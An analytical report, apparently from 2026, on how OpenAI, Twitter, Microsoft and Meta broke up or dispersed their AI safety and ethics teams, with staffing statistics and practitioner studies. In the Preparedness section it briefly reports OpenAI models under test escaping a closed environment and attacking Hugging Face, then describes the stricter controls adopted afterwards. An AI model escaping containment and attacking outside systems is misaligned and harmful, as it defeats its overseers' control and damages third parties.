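OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in early 2026. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had disbanded a fourth team, Preparedness, which OpenAI denies. Superalignment and Preparedness clearly worked under the catastrophic-risk definition of safety, so the breakup of Superalignment alone shows that teams concerned with bias and exclusion are not the only ones companies break up.

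### Superalignment and the promised computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control a superintelligence, a hypothetical system smarter than all humans combined. The company said such a system might try to kill or enslave people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. The company promised the team a fifth of the compute it had already secured, spread over four years. Compute is time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the team needed it to test its ideas on large models.

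*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never got that share. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn it received a far smaller amount through the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget rounds. The team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

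Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what the promise meant, and one of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. The team might have expected 20 units every year, or 5 units a year for four years. OpenAI could also have given it 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years and the remaining 14 to 17 in the fourth. If the team received 2 units in the roughly ten months it lasted, that would clearly break a promise of 20 units a year and fall short of 5 a year, but it would be on schedule if most of the compute was due in the fourth year.

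All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team received nothing close to 20% of the July 2023 total. The third reading is still possible, but it is a poor defence of OpenAI. The company had publicly called the problem urgent, so it had little reason to leave most of the compute to the last year, and it disbanded the team before the first year was over. OpenAI could still argue that it had promised the compute to the effort and not to one team, in which case alignment research elsewhere in the company would count. Testing that argument would require figures for how much compute OpenAI used on all of this research.

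The sources disagreed about when the shortage started. Five said that it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days after a staff revolt. Sutskever never came back to work. He had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its budget, much as Twitter's ethics team had depended on executives whom Musk removed. One source said that the shortage dated from the team's first months, in which case the boardroom fight would explain less of it.

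OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. The company then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and described a different approach to safety, with more weight on rigorous testing of models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival developer, to lead a new team (Improve the News, *Anthropic hires former OpenAI safety lead to head up new team*, 2024).

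Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing money as well as their jobs. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who broke it or refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the provision, and that the company had never enforced it and would change the paperwork. Leike's open criticism was therefore unusual, and other former employees' earlier silence is weak evidence that they were content.

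### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team worked more on policy than on experiments. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, led work on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system as capable as a person. He resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI, and the company absorbed his team into other departments, according to the newsletter Obsolete. The team's size is unclear.

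Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He added that he did not think the company's leaders would find this controversial, and that whether the labs were on track to be ready in time was a separate question. He said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish. Gebru's dispute with Google also concerned publication, but Brundage chose to resign, and nobody has reported that OpenAI pushed him out.

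Some people left soon after the reorganisations. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reported that Rosie Campbell, another safety researcher, had also left, and described a series of resignations in which people often cited changes in the company's culture and too little investment in safety.

Mission Alignment is a weaker example of a safety team, despite its name. Its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Ftrain, the team's purpose was to communicate that mission to the public and to employees.

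Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead the mission alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". OpenAI lost a group that could remind colleagues of its mission, but the closure is weak evidence of how much research the company was doing on dangerous models. Achiam announced in July 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI after nearly nine years. The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026) reported that he gave no single reason and now thought it possible to pursue the mission from outside an AI laboratory.

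### Preparedness: what is in dispute

OpenAI's Preparedness team, set up in late 2023, looked for catastrophic risks in the models the company was building. The team followed the Preparedness Framework, which set out how OpenAI would measure and limit dangers in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For example, the team was supposed to find out before release whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

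Its leadership changed repeatedly. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the first head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning. His replacement, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in early 2025 and became what he called an intern on a healthcare team. Obsolete reported both changes and said OpenAI had announced neither. A former senior employee told the newsletter that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

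When Candela left, a spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI now spread preparedness work across several teams, and that a committee of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, handled all governance. OpenAI had therefore begun dispersing the work more than a year before the dispute of August 2026. In February 2026 it hired another head, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic, according to The Verge's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team* (2026).

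In July 2026 the company reorganised safety more broadly. Johannes Heidecke, who led Safety Systems, told staff that he was leaving (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*). In a memo, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. OpenAI said it reorganised the teams because safety work needed a more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

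Google and Meta had made a similar argument for moving responsible-AI staff closer to developers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* accepted that argument but noted that an independent team can act as a counterweight to the people who want a more capable model sooner. Under the new structure, Glaese was responsible for both research and safety, so she would often have to settle conflicts between the two herself.

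The Financial Times reported the following month that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July as part of "streamlining" before a planned stock-market listing. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. The report drew wide attention because, earlier in July, OpenAI models under test had escaped a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

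OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety". In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget corrected its own article and apologised. It wrote that Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness and that, to its knowledge, nothing else about the team had changed. He now works on self-improving AI, according to The Verge.

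An 18 August update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report despite the denial, and that OpenAI did not dispute that senior staff now ran separate areas. Nobody appeared to have lost a job.

| Point | Financial Times report | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team still exist? | No, OpenAI disbanded it in late July | Yes |
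| Who handles biological and cyber risk? | Senior staff in existing teams | Research leaders for each area |
| Who is above them? | Not specified in the accounts of the report | Jain, the head of safety |

The disagreement is mainly over whether this arrangement amounts to a team. In its statement, OpenAI did not name a new head of Preparedness or say whether the research leaders shared a budget or staff. Sharing either would make OpenAI's description more convincing, since specialists who report to the same executive may not work closely together.

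The difference could matter for risks that span several areas. If a model were moderately good at both hacking and improving its own code, the specialist in each area might not raise an alarm, although the combination could be more dangerous than either ability alone. Constantin wrote that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. The Safety Advisory Group may have one, because its job in 2025 included judging test results and deciding which safeguards a model needed. But Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the group then, left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), so the company changed several of the people responsible for coordinating this work within about a month.

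### Harm reduction inside OpenAI

OpenAI also employed people to work on harms from products already in use, but organised them differently from Google and Twitter. It had a trust and safety division until 2023. The division's head, Dave Willner, stepped down that July, and by December the company had stopped looking for a successor. It divided responsibility among Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems was the closest of the three to harm reduction because it worked on the safe release of both current and future models. Gizmodo also lists Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health and left about a year after Brundage.

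Chloé Bakalar joined OpenAI as AI ethics lead in August 2025, after about six years at Meta, where she was chief ethicist and worked ethical principles into Facebook and Instagram. She left in July 2026 without a public announcement. According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, she worked mainly on ethical approaches to model development, how people interact with AI, and the debate about machine consciousness. A person familiar with her role said she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that it had not replaced her.

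Only part of this job was the kind of harm reduction that responsible-AI teams do. Studying how people interact with a chatbot could reveal that some users come to depend on it, which is a harm from a product in use. Machine consciousness is a different matter, because it concerns whether the system itself could have experiences that matter. The description of the job does not include fairness audits, so her departure is not evidence that OpenAI stopped measuring bias, but it left the company without anyone whose whole job was ethics.

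OpenAI responded that "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams consider ethics while building models. Microsoft had defended its dispersed structure in much the same way, though it had also kept a central office with mandatory rules. Bakalar told a conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that no AI developer should have just one person as its "moral centre". She was arguing for more people to share the work, so a company that cites shared responsibility after losing its only ethicist needs to show who those other people are. Bakalar declined to comment on why she left.

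### Resignations and transfers instead of layoffs

Twitter removed its team in a single layoff, and Microsoft transferred most of its ethics and society team before laying off the rest. No comparable layoff appears in the reports on OpenAI's four teams.

| Team | Last known size | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter META | At least 7 | Layoff of all but one |
| Microsoft ethics and society | About 30 in 2020, 7 at the end | Transfers, then a layoff |
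| OpenAI Superalignment | About 25 after its leaders left | Leaders resigned, others moved |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness | Unclear | Leader resigned, others moved |
| OpenAI Mission Alignment | 7 | All moved, leader given a new title |
| OpenAI Preparedness | Unclear | Head replaced in his role by leaders for each area; end of team disputed |

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams after their leaders resigned. The company may have contributed to their decisions to leave, since Leike had struggled to get compute and Brundage had wanted more freedom to publish. If OpenAI had addressed those complaints, both might have stayed, and it would have had less reason to dissolve their teams. It could also have appointed new leaders when they left.

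Financial pressure explains less about the breakup of OpenAI's teams than about the cuts at Twitter. OpenAI's annual revenue rose from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), while Twitter's new owner said his company was losing millions of dollars a day. A growing company can find other work for its researchers, and it has a strong reason to try because rivals will hire them, as Anthropic hired Leike. OpenAI's teams were broken up even though they worked on catastrophic risk, but their members had good prospects inside the company and elsewhere.

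Layoff figures would not include the staff OpenAI lost through resignation. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an August 2024 estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16. That loss of about 47% is close to the share of its whole workforce that Twitter laid off in November 2022, but at OpenAI people gave up and left one by one. The estimate comes from a single critic who had already left, and it depends on whose work he counted as AGI safety.

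Executives outside safety also left OpenAI in summer 2026. The chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer announced their departures in the same week that news of Bakalar's exit came out. One of Axios's sources described the changes as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. This makes it harder to argue that OpenAI singled out safety staff, but it does not explain why the company replaced the chief revenue officer and left the ethics post empty.

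### What OpenAI kept and built

OpenAI continued to test its models for catastrophic risks after each of these teams was broken up. In April 2025 it published a second version of its Preparedness Framework, which gave more detail on who makes decisions. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, welcomed the update but criticised it for dropping a promise to test versions of models specially trained for risky fields such as bioengineering.

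The company also kept publishing system cards, its reports on the safety tests it has run on a model, though some have been missing or late. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model, and released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing its system card.

OpenAI's board has had a Safety and Security Committee since May 2024. Altman was an original member but had left it by September, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. These changes made the committee more independent of management. The Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, consists of employees.

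After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced stricter controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes two safety reviews that a model must pass, one before it moves from research to use by employees and another before its release to customers. The company also uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has withheld one, GPT-6.1 Astra, for failing to meet its safety standards. Those are substantial sacrifices for a developer. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee "may" examine the company's decisions, so some reviews could end without reaching either body.

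That month the company also began admitting outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Altman had pledged in September to give such evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of that pledge. For example, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

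David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, doubts that such procedures have been enough. He resigned after three and a half years and wrote in The Atlantic in October 2026 that OpenAI was failing to take the care he thought necessary as it "sprints from one launch to the next". CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports his argument that advanced AI needs safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson's criticism predates the company's November account of the new reviews, but he had worked inside the earlier system, and he objected to the pace of launches rather than a shortage of safety documents.

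## Were these teams cut more than others?

People who work on responsible AI often say that technology companies cut ethics teams first when they reduce staff. The simplest test is to compare each team's staff cuts with those across its company at the time.

| Team | Peak size | Size at the end | Kind of loss | Company-wide cut at the time | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ethical AI, 2020–21 | Unknown | Team did not end | Two dismissals | None | The rest of the team |
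| Twitter META, November 2022 | At least 7 | At least 7 | Layoff of all but one | About 50% | One person, who soon quit |
| Microsoft ethics and society, October 2022 to March 2023 | About 30 | 7 | Transfers, then a layoff | About 5% | Office of Responsible AI, staff in product groups |
| Meta Responsible Innovation, September 2022 | About 24 | About 24 | Mainly dispersal | None yet, 13% two months later | Teams for single issues |
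| Meta Responsible AI, November 2023 | Nearly 40 | About 25 | Dispersal | Layoffs earlier in the year | Staff in AI product groups, launch reviewers |
| OpenAI Superalignment, May 2024 | Unknown | About 25 | Leaders resigned, others moved | None reported | Other safety teams |
| OpenAI Mission Alignment, early 2026 | Unknown | 7 | Dispersal | None reported | Other safety teams |

Google's Responsible Innovation team and OpenAI's AGI Readiness and Preparedness teams are missing because their sizes are unknown.

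The six teams had about 95 members when they ended. At least 13 of them lost their jobs, seven at Microsoft and six or more at Twitter, and most of the others moved to different work in the same company. Twitter's team may have had more than seven members, and Meta did not promise everyone in Responsible Innovation another job, so the true number of job losses is probably higher, though still far below 95. The count also leaves out people who were already gone when their team ended, such as about 15 from Meta's Responsible AI team.

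### The odds at Microsoft and Twitter

When Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, it laid off all seven remaining members. Popular Science put the company-wide cut at roughly 5% of staff. But Microsoft had already transferred most of the team, Platformer reported, and the seven layoffs equal about 23% of the team's peak size of about 30 people.

That is still more than four times the company's rate. The comparison is loose because it sets a 2020 headcount against a 2023 layoff. Some of the 30 may have left for ordinary reasons in between, and some may have lost their jobs in earlier layoffs. Microsoft laid off nearly 1,000 people in October 2022, the month it reorganised the team (Hetzner, 2022, *Recession-proof Microsoft lays off nearly 1,000 employees across the company*). That was only about 0.5% of the workforce, and it is unclear whether it included anyone from the ethics and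 society team.

Twitter cut about half its staff. If each person had an independent 50% chance of being cut, a team of *n* people would lose everyone, or everyone but one, with probability (*n* + 1)/2ⁿ. This is because there are 2ⁿ equally likely outcomes for the team, including one in which everybody goes and *n* in which exactly one person stays.

| Team size | Chance that at most one person stays | Roughly |
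|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 / 128 | 1 in 16 |
| 10 | 11 / 1,024 | 1 in 93 |
| 15 | 16 / 32,768 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 20 | 21 / 1,048,576 | 1 in 50,000 |

Nobody has published the size of Twitter's team, so on this assumption its loss could be anything from mildly surprising to almost impossible. The same method gives a more extreme result for Microsoft. If each of the last seven people had a 5% risk, the chance of losing all of them was about 1 in 1.3 billion. Among all 30 people, the chance of losing seven or more at the same risk was about 1 in 1,700.

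These numbers are evidence only against the assumption used to calculate them, that managers pick people to lay off one at a time and at random. Companies rarely do this. They often decide which projects to stop and then lay off everyone working on them.

Suppose a company of 7,500 people has 500 teams of 15 and closes 250 of them by lottery. It loses half its staff, as Twitter did, but each team has a 50% chance of disappearing completely. The loss that had odds of 1 in 2,000 when managers picked individuals now has a 50% chance of happening, and neither calculation depends on the company's attitude to ethics.

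The closure of Twitter's team is therefore weak evidence of hostility. Even if Musk's managers had been certain to close it because of what it did, its closure would be only twice as likely as under the lottery of whole teams. Microsoft's managers probably chose ethics and society for a reason, since a lottery that closed 5% of teams would have been unlikely to pick it. But the reason need not have been the subject of its work. They might have been just as willing to close an engineering team that was down to seven people and whose other members already worked in product groups.

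### The comparison that is missing

A fair test would compare responsible-AI teams with other units of similar size, but even complete figures from one company would leave some doubt. A hypothetical company might close 40 of its 400 teams of five to 15 people, including two of the four that work on responsible AI. That is a closure rate of 50% for responsible-AI teams against 10% overall, which looks like discrimination. But if each of the four had an independent 10% risk of closure, two or more would still close about 5% of the time.

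Comparing responsible-AI teams with other teams that have no product or revenue of their own, such as user research, would help separate the effect of working on ethics from the effect of having no direct role in sales. This would require figures from many companies. Companies announce how many jobs they cut and sometimes which departments were affected, but they do not publish lists of the teams they closed and kept.

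Uneven cuts are normal, judging by the few departmental figures that exist. When Meta laid off 13% of its workforce in November 2022, it cut its recruiting team nearly in half, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta job cuts affect technology, business and recruitment teams* (2022). Recruiters lost their jobs at more than three times the company-wide rate because a shrinking company hires fewer people.

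Reorganisations are also common outside responsible AI. Meta had no mass layoff on that scale in 2024, but one person told Fortune (2024) that team-specific reorganisations felt "constant" and that Reality Labs, the virtual-reality division, went through one "every few months". *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* reports that the summer 2022 reorganisation that moved Meta's Responsible AI team also moved a product group, an augmented-reality group and the company's basic research laboratory.

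### Meta's Probability team

In its November 2022 layoff, Meta eliminated all of Probability, a research team that applied machine learning to the company's own infrastructure. The team had nothing to do with ethics, and its elimination is the best counterexample to the claim that ethics teams are cut first. Thomas Ahle, a research scientist laid off with the team, said it had 50 members besides managers, VentureBeat reported. Nineteen worked on Bayesian modelling, a branch of statistics that revises estimates as evidence comes in. Another 17 worked on AI for designing chips and compilers, and 14 on recommendations and making machine learning more efficient.

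If each of the 50 had faced an independent 13% risk, the chance of losing them all would be 0.13^50, or about 5 × 10^-45. That is far less likely than the loss of Twitter's ethics team, but it doesn't show that Meta was hostile to Bayesian statistics, because all 50 were lost when Meta closed their unit.

Probability did resemble an ethics team in some ways. Georgios Gousios, a former member, told VentureBeat that its work was "orthogonal to everyday software production", because it invented methods to make other teams more efficient. An outside researcher thought such work might become central to machine-learning products in five to ten years. Zuckerberg had told employees that he was moving resources to a few priorities, including advertising and the AI that recommends posts, and was reviewing what Meta spent on infrastructure. Both kinds of team fit that plan poorly because they were central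 and their benefits were distant.

Meta's Responsible AI team survived the same layoff and lasted another year. This is only limited evidence that Meta wasn't singling out ethics staff, since it had disbanded Responsible Innovation two months earlier and may also have cut some Responsible AI jobs in November. Still, a company set on cutting ethics staff first would probably not have closed Probability and kept a team whose whole job was responsible AI.

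Meta has since cut technical AI staff too. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in October 2025 the company laid off more than 600 people from its AI research, product and infrastructure teams but spared a newer laboratory. R&D World put the AI unit at just under 3,000 people afterwards, so the unit had lost about one in six. Meta also cut more than 100 people from its risk organisation that week, which would be a similar share if about 600 people had worked there and a larger one if fewer had.

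### Which endings make the news

The known cases are also a skewed sample. The seven people Microsoft laid off from its ethics and society team got their own headlines because of the work they did. If Microsoft had closed a seven-person team that tested printer drivers, few people outside the company would have heard of it.

Growth in these teams attracts less attention than cuts. Microsoft disclosed in its own transparency report that 50 or more responsible-AI "champions" joined its network in 2023. After the Twitter layoffs, Triveni Gandhi of Dataiku told VentureBeat that she saw a "sense of resolve" among her business clients, who wanted to put responsible AI into practice and avoid Twitter's reputation. Dataiku sells software to such clients, so she had an interest in saying this, but if some of them did hire people, the hiring would probably not have made the news.

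A list of closures cannot show what share of teams close. Suppose 100 companies each have a responsible-AI team, and 10% of the remaining teams close each year. After five years, newspapers could have reported 41 closures. That would look like a purge, even though 59 teams would still exist and other kinds of team might be closing just as fast.

News coverage misses losses as well as growth. It can overlook quiet demotions and the loss of people who aren't in a company's headcount. Ahlawat and colleagues found that contractors and volunteers did much to shape AI ethics practices alongside full-time staff. When a company doesn't renew a contract, or a manager tells a volunteer to work on something else, the work stops without a layoff. It is therefore hard to say whether press reports make the field look more or less fragile than it is.

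### Did the jobs disappear or move?

Data on the whole field avoid this problem, but each source counts something different. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, by Sentinella and colleagues, draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries. Of the organisations covered, 77% were working on AI governance, meaning the rules and procedures by which an organisation controls its use of AI. The survey counted people "tasked with" AI governance, so a lawyer who gives it one afternoon a week may count as much as a full-time specialist.

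Only ten of these 671 organisations expected to need no additional staff in the next year, and 78% expected to need between one and ten. Yet IAPP found that only 8% were recruiting an AI governance professional. Most seem to have planned to give the work to people they already employed, which Sentinella and colleagues describe as the usual way to start.

Those people often work in privacy. The privacy department had primary responsibility for AI governance in 22% of organisations, legal and compliance in another 22%, and ethics and compliance in 6%. In a separate IAPP survey of privacy staff, 80% had taken on extra duties, and 68% of that group, or about 54% of everyone surveyed, had taken on AI governance. Since IAPP represents privacy professionals, its surveys probably overstate how much of the work falls to them.

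Job advertisements show a similar pattern. In *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026) analysed 1,143 American advertisements for privacy jobs from summer 2025. More than half mentioned AI, and employers often added AI governance to existing privacy roles, though some advertised dedicated posts. The most common title was privacy counsel, with 59 advertisements, compared with 28 for privacy engineers. Yener and colleagues treat advertisements as signals of what employers want, not as a count of people hired. They searched for privacy job titles, so they would have missed a typical post for a fairness researcher.

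Indeed Hiring Lab (2025), the job site's research arm, measured the share of AI-related job advertisements in 22 countries that used terms such as "responsible AI" or "AI ethics". The share rose from almost nothing in 2019 to 0.9% in 2025, and it rose faster from 2024, after Twitter, Microsoft and Meta had closed their teams. Demand for these skills therefore grew while some of the best-known employers were breaking up the teams that had them.

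The level is still very low. Nearly 5% of all job advertisements mentioned AI in February 2026, according to a later Indeed Hiring Lab analysis. If about 1% of those also mentioned responsible AI, that is about one advertisement in 2,000. Mentioning responsible AI also doesn't mean that the job is in that field. In the United States the share was highest in law, at 3.5%, where an employer may simply want a lawyer who uses AI carefully. The search terms included "AI governance" and "AI safety", so the figure mixes compliance work and research on catastrophic risk with work on fairness.

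The most quoted figure for growth in AI governance roles is probably a mistake. The summary of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the growth of AI-specific governance roles in 2025 as 17%, and Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, repeated this as evidence that the profession was maturing fast. But the underlying chart gives the share of organisations where a dedicated AI governance role had primary responsibility for AI governance, which rose from 14% to 17%. It does not measure the number of jobs.

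Even that rise may not be real. The data come from a survey run with McKinsey, and McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that the latest round covered about 500 organisations. If the earlier round was a similar size, sampling error could easily produce a three-point change. Sampling error is less likely to explain the rise from 13% to 19% in the share of organisations that put their risk or compliance department in charge.

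### Compliance jobs and fairness research

Almost all the measured growth is in compliance. Compliance staff keep a register of the company's AI systems, assess risks on a standard form and check that each use is lawful. Some of this overlaps with what responsible-AI teams did, but a compliance officer can do the job without running a fairness audit.

The same survey suggests that fairness work shrank while compliance grew. Stanford HAI reported that the share of organisations with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% between 2024 and 2025, but the share actively reducing risks to equity and fairness also fell, from 29% to 22%. Over the same period, the share working to reduce inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%, and the share working on cybersecurity rose from 53% to 61%. These figures come from managers describing their own companies, most of which use AI without developing it, so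 they don't show how many fairness researchers Google or Microsoft employs.

Spending on responsible AI is also a poor guide to the number of fairness jobs. Among companies with at least $30 billion in revenue, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more on it, but that spending includes software and legal services as well as specialist staff.

Compliance jobs are not safe either. The median privacy team shrank from eight people to five between the 2025 and 2026 surveys by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff. ISACA says the 2026 survey had more than 1,800 respondents, though different people may have answered each year. Laws have covered privacy for much longer than AI fairness, so if privacy teams are shrinking too, a responsible-AI team that loses a third of its staff may be doing no worse than teams in related fields. The decline in privacy staffing also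 means that many organisations are giving AI governance to departments that are losing people.

The most direct way to find out whether fairness jobs disappeared or moved would be to follow the people who held them. A researcher could take everyone who listed a responsible-AI post in 2020, record what they were doing in 2026, and do the same for a matched group from user research or infrastructure. No study of this kind seems to exist. It would also need to record the work people do as well as their job titles, because a former member of Microsoft's ethics team who now works in a design group could spend anywhere from none to half of her week on fairness.

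## What studies of practitioners say makes these teams weak

Interviews with practitioners suggest some reasons why companies find these teams easy to cut, which counts of closures and job advertisements cannot show. Practitioners at many companies say that they can find a problem but cannot make anyone fix it, and that when they do prevent harm, they have little evidence of it at budget time.

### Low priority, better procedures

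The broadest evidence comes from the review by Deng and colleagues, which covers papers up to August 2025. More than 120 of its 161 papers report that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The complaint recurs from the earliest papers, in 2019, to the latest. Managers hire for products first and assign engineers and data scientists to the core models, so few people with the skills to test for fairness are available to do it. Those who do the work often take on tasks outside their own jobs, which the studies identify as a cause of burnout.

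Teams particularly lack people in design, user-facing and policy roles, and the roles that companies have created in these areas are often insecure. Start-ups find it even harder to support the work, so Google, Microsoft and Meta were probably among the better places to do it.

The figure of 120 is the number of papers that mention the problem, so it doesn't measure how many companies have it. Some of the more specific claims are supported by far fewer studies. Deng and colleagues write that many studies describe the teams as severely understaffed, but they cite only one there, a study of people who use interpretability tools. They cite three studies, including the interview studies by Rakova and colleagues and Ali and colleagues, for the claim that design and policy posts are fragile.

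The review also reports progress. Since 2023, studies have found that some developers run fairness tests out of habit, some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets, and some product teams must complete checklists. Fairness can still be a low priority in such companies, because a company can require a test without allowing enough time for it. Jessie Smith and colleagues (2025), whose study is in the review, found that fairness specialists had built dedicated testing procedures, but unreasonable deadlines limited them to superficial checks.

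Layoffs may also have changed whom researchers could interview. If companies cut their more exploratory teams first, researchers recruiting participants in 2024 would have found mostly people in established posts. The field would then look more professional even if no company had improved. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies that met its criteria, so they were partly assessing their own work and industry. This matters more for the review's account of progress than for its finding about low priority, which does not flatter Microsoft.

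### Three earlier studies

Rakova and colleagues interviewed practitioners in late 2019 and sorted the practices they described into common, emerging and hoped-for. It was common for nobody to be accountable for harms, for staff to weigh fairness against product performance with poor information, and for the company to act only under outside pressure. Interviewees hoped that companies would one day anticipate harms and count a product's effects on society among its results.

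The researchers presented early findings at a workshop during a machine-learning conference. One recommendation from the workshop was to give people at several levels of a company veto power. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the study, later led Twitter's ethics team, which seems to have advised product groups without any such power.

In a 2023 study, Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They included four people who worked in machine learning but not on responsible AI, to learn how the ethics staff looked from outside. Most product teams were friendly, but the ethics staff had no authority, so their success depended on persuasion and on finding a sympathetic colleague in the right team.

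Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed practitioners between February and July 2023, soon after the layoffs at Twitter and during those at Microsoft. The participants came from eight companies, and half worked at social-media companies and half at companies that sell to businesses. The researchers included people who had left the field within the past three years, because a sample of current staff would have missed those whose teams no longer existed. Several participants lost their jobs in layoffs before or after their interviews.

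### Policies without results

Ali and colleagues explain much of what they heard through decoupling, a gap either between a company's policy and its practice or between its practice and the intended result. Suppose the payments company announces that it audits every new model for fairness. If nobody runs the audits, its practice does not match its policy. If the team runs every audit and files a report, but managers launch the models unchanged, the staff have followed the policy but the models are no fairer.

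Ali and colleagues consider responsible AI especially prone to what organisation scholars call "means-ends decoupling", in which an organisation carries out a policy but the work has little connection to the policy's goals. The results of responsible-AI work are hard to measure, and the work responds to outside demands for fairness, while the company's main business is launching products. Organisations often deal with such a conflict by keeping the new activity separate from their main business.

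As an informal check, the researchers wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own company. Six replies are far too few for an estimate, but one of the formal interviews was consistent with them. A director at a large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because the company was well managed and such problems rarely came up, although academics had criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

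If a responsible-AI team is kept separate from product development, the company can close it without delaying any launches. The company does lose some support for its public claim to take ethics seriously, but a smaller team or a published set of principles may support that claim almost as well.

Formal procedures do not necessarily give a team influence. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures told Ahlawat and colleagues that when the team joined a major launch three months before the deadline, it heard, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." But Ali and colleagues reject the view that the whole effort is ethics washing, because staff did get some products changed. Their results varied with the people involved, as one would expect when the outcome depends on persuasion.

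### From a weak position to a budget cut

The studies mostly describe working conditions and only occasionally discuss the budget decisions that follow. The causal chains below connect the two, and the last step in each is partly inference.

| Weak point | What happens next | What the person setting the budget sees |
|---|---|---|
| The team has no veto | Product teams postpone or ignore its advice | Few changes that the team can claim |
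| Harm that it prevents leaves no record | The team cannot say what it saved | A cost with no measurable return |
| Its reviews delay launches | Product managers avoid it or complain | An obstacle when speed matters |
| Its written findings could help someone sue | Managers discourage audits | A source of legal risk |
| It depends on one executive | The executive leaves or loses influence | Nobody senior who objects to a cut |

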